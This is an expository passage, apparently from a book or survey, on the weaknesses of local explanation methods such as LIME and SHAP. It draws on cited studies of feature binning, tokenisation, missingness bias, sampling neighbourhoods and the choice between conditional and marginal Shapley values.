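Text has natural components, since deleting a word still leaves a text. The problem with text comes from adding up the words' effects. Suppose a sentiment model gives the scores in the second column below, and an explainer fits a linear formula to all four texts with equal weight.

| Words present | Model's score | Linear fit | Model minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
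| "bad" | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The best linear formula starts at −0.5 and adds 0.8 for "not" and 0 for "bad". It misses every score by 0.5 and explains about 39% of the variance. On its own, "not" lowers the score slightly and "bad" lowers it by 1, but the formula, read as an explanation, makes "not" look like a positive word and "bad" look irrelevant.

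An exact description of the model needs one more term:

$$F = -1\cdot\text{bad} \;-\; 0.2\cdot\text{not} \;+\; 2\cdot(\text{not and bad}).$$

The last term is the negation the model has learned, and the largest of the three. The linear formula drops this term and spreads its effect over the single words. SHAP, with the empty text as its baseline, gives the same two values, each of which differs by 1 from the model's score for that word alone.

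Fitting more locally does not help. If the explainer ignores the empty text because it is too far from the original, the three remaining scores determine the formula, and "not" gets 1.8 and "bad" gets 1.0. The formula now fits those three texts perfectly, but "bad" looks like strong praise. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) report a real example of this pattern in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They applied LIME to a neural network's verdict on "This is not bad." and got positive weights for both words. They explain that only the combination of the two words is responsible for the verdict and that LIME does not model interactions explicitly. English speakers reading such a chart can supply the negation themselves, but with a model of blood tests they would lack the knowledge to make a similar correction.

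### What image LIME computes

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out mathematically what LIME's weights mean for images. The standard software switches each patch on with probability one half and usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive weights. They proved that the weights settle down as the number of perturbations grows. If the neighbourhood is very wide, the weight of patch $j$ approaches

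$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\bigr).$$

This equals the model's average output with the patch on minus its average output with the patch off, when all the other patches are switched on or off at random. For the words of "not bad", the formula again gives 0.8 and 0.

The proof gives only a loose upper bound on how many perturbations LIME needs. The bound grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width of the neighbourhood. At the default width of 0.25, this second factor is $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$, whereas LIME uses 1,000 perturbations by default. In Garreau and Mardaoui's tests on handwritten digits, 1,000 perturbations were enough to give weights close to the predicted ones.

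One of those tests used a model that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape extends over $p$ patches, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, even one that contains only a sliver of the shape. Only relevant patches receive any weight, which Garreau and Mardaoui find reassuring. But the size of the weights depends on where the patch borders fall, and the weights do not show that the model outputs 1 only when every piece of the shape is bright.

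If a model detects a shape only when all four patches it covers are present, the explainer's linear formula gives each patch a weight of 1/8. A model that adds 1/8 to its score for each of these patches would get the same weights and an identical highlighted picture, even though it gives partial credit for any part of the shape. The formula fits the two models differently, explaining all the variance in the additive model's outputs but only about 27% in the shape detector's. A user who sees the picture without these percentages cannot tell which kind of model is being explained.

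For a linear model with a coefficient $\lambda_u$ for each pixel value $\xi_u$, the weight of patch $J_j$ has a simple form whatever the width of the neighbourhood:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u\in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u),$$

where $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the value that the explainer substitutes. A patch whose substitute resembles the original therefore gets a weight near zero, however much the model relies on it. The blank explanation of the sepia model is an instance of this.

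The formula also connects LIME to Integrated Gradients. Replacing each $\lambda_u$ with the average slope of a network between the image and its substitute turns the sum into the total of the Integrated Gradients of all the pixels in the patch. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the top five patches from LIME with the top five from this sum, using 1,000 images at a time. They divided the number of shared patches by the number of patches on either list, a measure of overlap that would be 0.05 by chance. The overlap was 0.99 for a simple network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a twelve-layer network. For InceptionV3, a large image classifier, it was 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared patches out of five.

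The two methods agree closely on simple networks but much less on the complex ones that people most want explained. Even where they list the same features, they give them different weights. The connection between the methods disappears for models without useful slopes, such as random forests, because the output of these models changes only in jumps and Integrated Gradients returns zero everywhere.

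### Where the patch borders fall

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show how much the way an image is divided can matter. They took a photograph that an Inception network classifies as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%, divided it into 11 patches, and filled every patch except one with its own average colour. The network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. The coloured blocks preserved the animal's outlines, so filling in a patch removed little of what the network needed. When the patches were filled with black instead, the probability was 9%, though black blocks are unfamiliar to the network.

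Filling a patch with its average colour hides less when the patch is small, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and a small patch already resembles its average. Sokol and Flach cut each of 100 photographs into between 5 and 40 patches and covered more and more of them. Average-colour filling changed the network's predictions less than any fixed colour did, and the gap widened as the patches shrank. A finer division can therefore give the explainer less information about each patch, even though the explanation looks more detailed.

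Adjacent patches also carry overlapping information. In *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), the two most important patches of the dog photograph have LIME weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first visible, the network gives "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%. Uncovering the second raises this to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points, while its weight suggests a gain of about 30. Either patch may be nearly sufficient on its own, which a sum of separate patch weights cannot express.

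### Binned numbers

Features such as age and blood pressure already mean something to people, but LIME's software by default divides each of them into four ranges with equal numbers of cases. It then treats the feature as "on" if a value lies in the same range as that of the person whose score is being explained, and "off" otherwise. According to *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a LIME weight for such a feature shows only whether being in that range, rather than anywhere outside it, raises or lowers the score.

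The explainer treats all values outside the patient's range alike, so a feature's weight can depend on how many samples fall below the range and how many above. Suppose a model's risk score depends only on blood pressure, and is 0.9 below the patient's range, 0.5 within it and 0.1 above it. If half of the samples outside the range are low and half are high, their average score is 0.5, the same as inside, so blood pressure gets a weight of 0. If three quarters are low, the average is 0.7 and the weight becomes −0.2, even though the model and the patient are the same. Sokol and Flach derive this dependence in general from the equations of linear regression, and conclude that one could manipulate an explanation by choosing how many samples to draw from each range.

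LIME sets the borders of the ranges according to how the data are distributed, without regard to where the model's output changes. If a loan model switches from "refuse" to "grant" at an income in the middle of a range, the explanation cannot show the threshold. Using ranges also adds randomness, because LIME must draw a specific number from each range before it can query the model.

Two recent studies measured how binning age affects explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that binning could move age by up to 20 places in SHAP's ranking of features that influence an income prediction. Patel (2026) tested the effect more carefully in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on 12 features to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then froze the model, divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges,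 and replaced each exact age with the midpoint of its range. Because LIME and SHAP both involve chance, Patel also reran each explainer on unchanged data to measure how much its results varied without binning.

SHAP's value for age changed by more than this noise in all six binning schemes, and LIME's did in only two. For between 45% and 94% of the people, SHAP's value for age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. However, the ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three were usually the same as before. The two studies are compatible, because a shift of 20 places is an extreme case and is impossible with 12 features. Patel also proves that, for SHAP, binning age inside a frozen model is equivalent to explaining the original model with age rounded in both the input and the comparison cases. Part of the change in the explanations therefore correctly reflects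 the changed input.

### Words and tokens

Language models read text as *tokens* rather than words. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, fragments or punctuation marks. In an example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), "Ostriches" is split into "O", "str", "ich" and "es". *Say Anything but This* (2026) found that words are often split even when the vocabulary has a single token for the whole word. Vocabularies also contain pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space, so deleting one word can change the token for the word next to it.

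An explainer that deletes whole words assigns "unhappy" a single weight, which cannot show whether the model treats "un" as a negation. Deleting tokens instead avoids this problem but produces weights for fragments such as "str" and "ich", which mean nothing to a reader. Adding up the token weights within each word gives one number per word but hides cases in which the tokens have opposite effects.

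A similar mismatch occurs in the output, where an explanation of why a model predicted a certain word may cover only the word's first fragment. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes attributions for the next word of a story that people listened to. When that word consists of several tokens, the attribution covers only the first, or the second if the first is empty. This convention is practical, and harmless for single-token words. For "ostriches", however, it would explain why the model predicted "O", which could begin many other words.

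### Concepts that matter because they are absent

LIME's flu example lists "no fatigue" as evidence against the diagnosis. It can do so because a patient's record has an entry for fatigue whether or not the patient is tired. A photograph has no entry for things it does not show, so a heat map made by switching patches off cannot list a missing object as evidence.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied networks that use the absence of concepts. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron is easy to build, since it needs only a negative connection from a detector of the concept and some other source that keeps it active when the concept is missing.

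In one experiment, a small network was trained to tell images that contain a green pixel from images that do not. Red and blue pixels raise its "no green" output, and green pixels lower it. Integrated Gradients, applied to an image without green, highlighted the red and blue pixels. This attribution is arithmetically correct, since those pixels do raise the output, but red and blue pixels occur equally often in both classes. The absence of green determines the class, and highlighting individual pixels cannot show that absence.

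Features can also suppress units in large image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activate each unit in the last layer before the output, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, a widely studied network, average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch, and to 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activates the unit least. The random patches control for the disturbance that any pasted patch causes. In several cases the suppressing patches came from related classes. For example, a unit important for recognising Border collies also responded to the absence of features of Leonbergers, another breed. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for suppression itself, because it consists of selected examples.

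The remedy is to compute the attribution for one class on images of other classes. For example, when Integrated Gradients is applied to the "no green" output on an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative value. The same technique showed why an attempt to correct a biased skin-lesion model had failed. In the training images, every benign lesion had a colourful sticker next to it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalizes the model for using the sticker as evidence for "benign". After this correction, the model recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a sticker, because it still used the *absence* of a sticker as evidence for "malignant". Penalizing that as well raised the figure to 43%. On images without stickers, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data.

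Hesse and colleagues report that the additional attributions roughly doubled the computation in this experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. The explanation also becomes less local, because somebody has to choose other photographs for a reader to look at before the reader can learn which absences mattered for one photograph.

### Richer explanations and what they cost

Sokol and Flach suggest improving the components by using groups of words in place of single words, and image regions that follow whole objects or that the user draws. With "not bad" as a single component, the explanation gives the phrase a weight of 0.8, which is correct and easy to read. But the weight still doesn't show whether the model has learned a general concept of negation or memorised the phrase. The number of candidate components also grows quickly with sentence length, and a sentence of 20 words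 contains 210 overlapping sequences of one or more consecutive words.

For numerical features, Sokol and Flach propose using a decision tree to place the borders where the outcome changes. On Boston house price data, a tree with 80 regions grouped similar prices together better than quartile binning did with 441. They tested this on recorded prices instead of a black box's predictions, so the result supports the principle, but they did not evaluate an actual explanation. Another option is to take the components from the model's own activations, which requires access to its internals.

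Another remedy keeps the components and adds interaction terms. A single extra term makes the description of "not bad" exact. But 20 words form 190 pairs and 1,000 words form 499,500. For groups of up to $d$ words among $n$, the number of terms grows like $n^d$. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reduce the work by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Their method chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel. It then decodes the important groups from the model's responses. The method handles about 1,000 components. On masked copies of long inputs, its fidelity to language models' outputs, which Kang and colleagues call faithfulness, is up to 20% better than that of methods without interactions.

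In one case, GPT-4o mini was given a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, and it answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction alone does not prove this, but it is a more useful lead than SHAP's result.

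Interactions are harder to read than weights, and there is more than one way to write them. SPEX uses terms that depend on whether an even or odd number of words in a group is present. In that form the "not bad" model becomes

$$F = -0.1 \;\pm\; 0.4 \;\pm\; 0.5,$$

where the 0.4 is added if "not" is present and subtracted otherwise, and the 0.5 is added if both words or neither are present and subtracted if only one is. This reproduces all four scores, and the 0.5 is exactly the error that the linear formula made. Yet few people would recognise negation in it, and the interaction that had a size of 2 in the earlier formula now has a size of 0.5. One can convert one form into the other, but the reader needs to know which one is on the page.

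Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow. Their method, SPEX, also fails if many interactions matter at once, and it can need tens of thousands of queries for a long text. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), achieves similar accuracy with about a tenth of the queries, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026). The same paper also questions whether the output suits human readers. SPEX agreed well with people's annotations of the evidence for an answer, but the annotations were plain lists, while SPEX returns logical combinations.

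A decision tree can express interactions in a more familiar form. For "not bad", the tree splits first on whether "not" is present, then on whether "bad" is, and its four end points hold the four scores. Sokol and Flach use such trees in LIMEtree and grow the tree until it fits well enough. The tree can become large. A photograph with 11 patches has 2,048 possible combinations, and in the worst case an exact tree needs an end point for each.

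Finally, one can explain the same prediction with several sets of components and compare the results. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest trying different families of explanation and keeping the one that agrees best with the model. For long texts, some methods start with paragraphs and then divide the important ones into sentences or words. The reader then has to reconcile several explanations, and the one with the highest fidelity may not be the best. When Patel switched LIME's own binning back on, the typical share of variance that its formula explained rose from 0.545 to 0.620. Selecting for fit would therefore favor the binned version, even though it describes the effect of an age range and can't show how the prediction changes from one year of age to the next.

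## How do the inputs an explainer tries shape what it reports?

Even if an explainer varies exactly the features that the model uses, it has to choose how far to vary them and what to put in their place. The surrogate then describes the model only over the inputs the explainer tried. Take a model with one feature and the output $f(x) = x^3 - x$, and an explainer that fits a straight line to it around $x = 0$. If the explainer draws its inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the best line is

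$$3\sigma^2 - 1.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ the slope is −0.97, so the feature appears to lower the output, but with $\sigma = 1$ the slope is 2 and the feature appears to raise it. Each line is the best fit over its own neighbourhood, so drawing more samples would not make the slopes agree.

### Eight explainers, one recipe

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explainers all fit a linear formula to the black box over some neighbourhood. The explainers differ in which inputs they try and in whether the formula has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

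| Explainer | Inputs it tries | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous data) | the original plus random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the original plus random noise | slopes |
| Plain gradient | the original plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | the original, scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the original, scaled by factors very close to 1 | slopes |
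| LIME | the original with random components off, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| SHAP (regression version) | the same, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | the original with components switched one at a time | outputs |

This helps to explain why different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a linear model multiplies a person's number of earlier loans by 2. Methods that add noise return the slope, 2, for everybody. Methods that scale features or switch them off return the slope times the person's own value, which is 10 for someone with five loans and 0 for someone with none. Han and colleagues count the second kind of answer as a failure to recover the model, and recommend adding noise when features are continuous. But that answer does correctly measure how much the score would change if the number of loans were zero. A 0 for someone with no loans doesn't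 mean that the model ignores loans.

Switching features on and off can also miss a dependence altogether. Suppose the model's output is $\sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x = 1$. The output is 0 both at this input and when the explainer replaces $x$ with 0, so the feature gets no weight, even though the output is 1 at $x = 0.5$.

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation is good everywhere. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the family of readable formulas, $\ell$ the error of a formula at an input, and

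$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x}\;\ell(f,g,x),$$

the largest error that even the best formula in the family makes somewhere. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its error reaches at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. The proof is short: every formula has some input at which its error is that large, and one can draw a neighbourhood that includes it. The theorem places no limit on how remote that input is, so by itself it gives little reason to distrust an explanation close to the point it explains. It also has no force if the black box belongs to the family $\mathcal{G}$, because then $d$ is zero.

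Their experiments matter more in practice. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 of its predictions with seven of the methods, and altered the features each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration therefore favours the explainers that use the same kind.

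### Good on average, poor at the point

A fidelity score computed over a whole neighbourhood can hide error near the explained input. Burger measured how much, using a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Burger chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 49% and 51%. Around each one, Burger drew 3,000 perturbations with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on them. Burger then compared the two models' probabilities on another 4,500 perturbations.

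The comparison uses the squared disagreement $D_\mu$ defined earlier, and a *skill score* built on it:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}.$$

Here $r$ is a simple reference predictor. In this experiment it is a constant, the network's average output over the perturbations used for fitting. A score of 1 means that the surrogate $g$ matches the model $f$ exactly, 0 means that it does no better than the constant, and a negative score means that it does worse. The score needs a reference because even a constant has low disagreement with the model where the model's output hardly varies.

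| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Close to the explained points, the disagreement was twice the overall figure. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The overall figure looks better because it is a weighted average over the regions $A_k$,

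$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_k \mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f),$$

and the innermost region holds only 4.3% of the samples. More features can make this worse. With ten features instead of two, the same noise would put fewer than two samples in a billion within a distance of 0.3.

Burger picked a hard case, in which the points lie on a curved boundary that a logistic regression can only approximate with a straight one, and the noise is about as wide as the crescents. The results show how much an average can hide, but not how much it usually hides. Refitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions gave almost the same result, 0.1093 near the points.

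### Impossible people

The samples may also describe people who could not exist. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult data, a set of American census records: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Adding independent Gaussian noise to 250 people's records broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of the copies. The figure was 73.2% for noise that preserved the correlations between features.

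Most of these people have no capital gains or losses, and both quantities are zero or more by definition. Adding noise makes each quantity negative about half the time, so at least one is negative in about three quarters of the copies. Correlated noise goes below zero just as often. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar real people broke no constraints.

The 73% figure is for Gaussian noise on these five features. LIME's own sampler, run on six features that did not include capital gains or losses, broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of cases. But many of its samples were still unusual. A detector that flagged 10% of real records flagged 36% of LIME's samples. Preserving correlations does make unusual samples less common when features are closely linked. In a breast cancer dataset where mean radius and mean perimeter correlate almost perfectly, 66% of samples were unusual with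 independent noise, compared with 12% with correlated noise.

None of this proves that the resulting explanations are wrong, so Burger also tested how much the samples change them. The test explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people from the Adult data. Burger ran LIME's fitting procedure on whole records from similar people, then on the same records with each column shuffled separately, which breaks the links between features. Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature for 20% of the people, compared with 8% when Burger drew a new set of whole records. Yet the squared disagreement between the explanations and the forest on nearby real people barely changed, from 0.00642 to 0.00656, so a fidelity check would have given no reason to prefer either set of explanations.

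With LIME's own sampler, the top feature differed for 90% of the people and the disagreement rose to 0.01718. That sampler differs from the others in several ways, including how far its inputs are from the person being explained, so the experiment cannot show which difference is responsible.

### Lower fidelity for some groups

An average over people can hide errors, just as an average over distances can. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared LIME's fidelity across groups, measured by how often the surrogate and the black box made the same yes-or-no decision. For a neural network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest score, out of five, was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For one that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, fidelity differed by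 20.6 points between men and women. Overall fidelity was above 85% in every case.

The gaps were smaller in other cases. They were about 1 to 2 points for networks that predict reoffending or deaths in intensive care, and at most 2.4 points when the black box was a logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can follow easily. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. SHAP showed no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions are defined to add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when the explanation kept only some features, as readable explanations usually do.

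Such gaps can distort an audit. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference in positive-decision rates between two groups under the surrogate equals the difference under the model plus the difference in the surrogate's average error for the two groups. If a surrogate overstates the approval rate for men by 3 points and understates it for women by 2, it adds 5 points to men's apparent advantage. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would wrongly attribute those 5 points to the model.

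Giving extra weight to the cases that a first surrogate got wrong narrowed LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. The causes of the gaps are less clear. In the intensive care data, limiting both models to ten features that carry little information about sex cut the gap in how often their decisions matched to 0.6 points or less, but that test used surrogates for the whole model instead of LIME. Another measure of fidelity still showed gaps of up to 6.6 points.

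### A blanked-out patch is also an input

LIME estimates what an image classifier would do without a patch of the image by replacing it with black or grey. But the classifier processes the replacement like any other part of the picture, so the replacement itself can affect the output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion *missingness bias*.

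Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of network on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and cannot run if part of it is missing. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can run on any subset of them. They removed more and more patches from each photograph, painting them black for ResNet-50 and leaving them out for ViT-S.

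When patches of a photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 often responded to the pattern of black squares. It labelled one masked flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When half of each photograph was black, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its original label or changed to a related one.

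The bias also affects LIME. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the lists overlapped barely more than random lists would. On ViT-S, the lists were necessarily identical, because patches were left out rather than filled with a colour.

A second test blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. It tried four rankings on both ViT-S and ResNet-50: the network's own, that of a network with the same design but a different random start, that of the other network, and a random one. For ViT-S, its own ranking changed predictions fastest, followed by that of the network with the same design. For ResNet-50, all four worked about equally well. LIME's ranking for ResNet-50 could still be better than a random one, because the damage from the black patches may have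 hidden any difference.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out largely fixed the problem, and its own ranking then did best. This helps a developer who can choose which model to deploy, but not someone who has to explain a decision already made, because the explanation would describe a different model from the one that made the decision.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same bias in medicine. A transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Their remedy leaves the network alone and corrects its list of output scores $z$ with a linear formula,

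$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs match the network's predictions on whole ones. Across medical images, exam questions and patient tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial rather than a flaw in the network's internal representations.

The correction may teach the model to predict "tumour" without the evidence, because its training target is the prediction for the whole scan even when the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also found that a model with built-in support for missing values can still be biased by them. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, accepts blank entries, but blanks made the bias worse on two of their three patient tables. The good behaviour of ViT-S without its patches therefore may not hold for other models that accept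 missing inputs, which need their own test.

### True to the model or true to the data?

SHAP has the same problem when it averages out absent features. Its marginal version, also called *interventional*, queries the model on improbable people. The conditional version avoids this by matching the replacement values to the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Researchers have since disagreed about which version is right.

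Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was correct all along. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number that somebody enters into the model. In the world, a person's income and education are linked. Inside the computer, changing the number for income leaves the number for education as it was. To find out which inputs cause the output, one should therefore fix the known inputs and let the others vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value set by hand,

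$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest. The right-hand side is the marginal version.

Janzing and colleagues also object that the conditional version can credit a feature the model ignores, as it did with the court-appointed lawyer. In their tests on linear models, the marginal version came closer to the right answer, but they defined the right answer as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what the marginal version computes for a linear model. Their case for the marginal version therefore depends on the causal argument, not on these tests.

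Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the marginal version relies on the model's outputs for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that these outputs may be meaningless. They tested this on data for which the correct explanation was known. In 99% of the records, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features reflect the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest values. The marginal version failed to rank them this way for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

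The marginal version failed because combining features from different records produces new outliers. The model had learned to detect records with some features near 0 and others near 1, so it flagged the explainer's own samples. The test suits the conditional version unusually well, since the model's only task is to detect broken correlations. Frye and colleagues also knew the distribution that generated the data, whereas in practice an analyst has to estimate it, and a poor estimate introduces other errors. They are also concerned about deception, because when an explainer queries a model away from its usual data, someone can build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

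The conditional version has a more basic limitation, which follows from another of their results. If a model predicts the true probability of each outcome, the conditional value of a set of known features becomes

$$v(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

the probability of the outcome $y$ given those features. The model $f$ has dropped out of the formula. Every perfectly accurate model would receive the same explanation, whichever of several interchangeable features it used. Frye and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the values then show how much information each feature carries. For someone who wants to know what a particular model computes, it is a serious drawback.

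Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that whether to use the conditional version depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index a share of the credit for the predictions, because it correlates with the features in the model. This could mislead a reader about the model's formula, but it could also alert an auditor to a sensitive trait that the model uses indirectly through correlated features.

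For a rejected loan applicant, Chen and colleagues prefer the marginal version. They changed applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal value measures the effect of exactly that change. The test also changes only the number on the form, while an applicant who actually changes one feature may change others with it.

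Chen and colleagues illustrate the conditional version with an example from cancer research. Using gene measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model that keeps few features. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because a gene the model had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene it had kept. This suits a biologist who wants to learn about the disease rather than the model. They conclude that being true to the model is the better choice for most explanations of AI systems, where the model is the subject.

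Researchers have not settled on one version of Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) seeks a compromise by restricting interventions to where the data lie. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and sets the marginal one aside. Sarpong and Commey endorse the rule that any paper with Shapley values should state which version it computes. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a large value means that the model uses a feature or only that the feature correlates with one it uses.

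## What do experiments show when the right answer is known?

When two explainers disagree about an ordinary model, there is no known right answer to check them against, and the more convincing explanation may be the worse one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this by comparing *saliency maps*, heat maps meant to show how much each pixel mattered to a network, with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A map that highlights a bird's outline therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because the edge detector draws a similar outline without using the network.

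Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deleting the highlighted features and watching the output can also fail as a check on an explanation, though it looks more objective. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "great" or "superb", and a review contains both. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the output, so whichever word is deleted first appears useless.

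Researchers have therefore built cases in which they know the answer beforehand. Some researchers explain a model whose formula they can read. Others plant a cue in the training data so that the model learns to use it, or scramble a trained model's weights and check whether the explanation changes.

### LIME's first tests

LIME did well when its inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, tested it on models that used a known set of words for each review. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME, which could also name ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the models used on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often leaves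 a tree's output unchanged.

This is a good result, but the test favored LIME. LIME switched words on and off, and the models' features were also words, so there could be no mismatch between components and features. The score also measures only whether LIME identifies the right words. An explanation of "not bad" that gave both words positive weights would get a perfect score.

In a second test, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other, but only in the training and validation data. They trained pairs of random forests that scored about the same on the validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on the test data, where the artificial features were useless. A simulated user distrusted any prediction whose LIME explanation included an artificial feature, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Across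 800 runs, the simulated user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the word-removal method. However, the simulation assumed that the user knew which features were artificial, which a real user would not.

Crowd workers who compared explanations of two classifiers were good at picking the one that generalized better. Both classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The second classifier was trained on cleaned data. It was less accurate than the first on the original posts but more accurate on web pages about the two subjects, at 69.0% compared with 57.3%.

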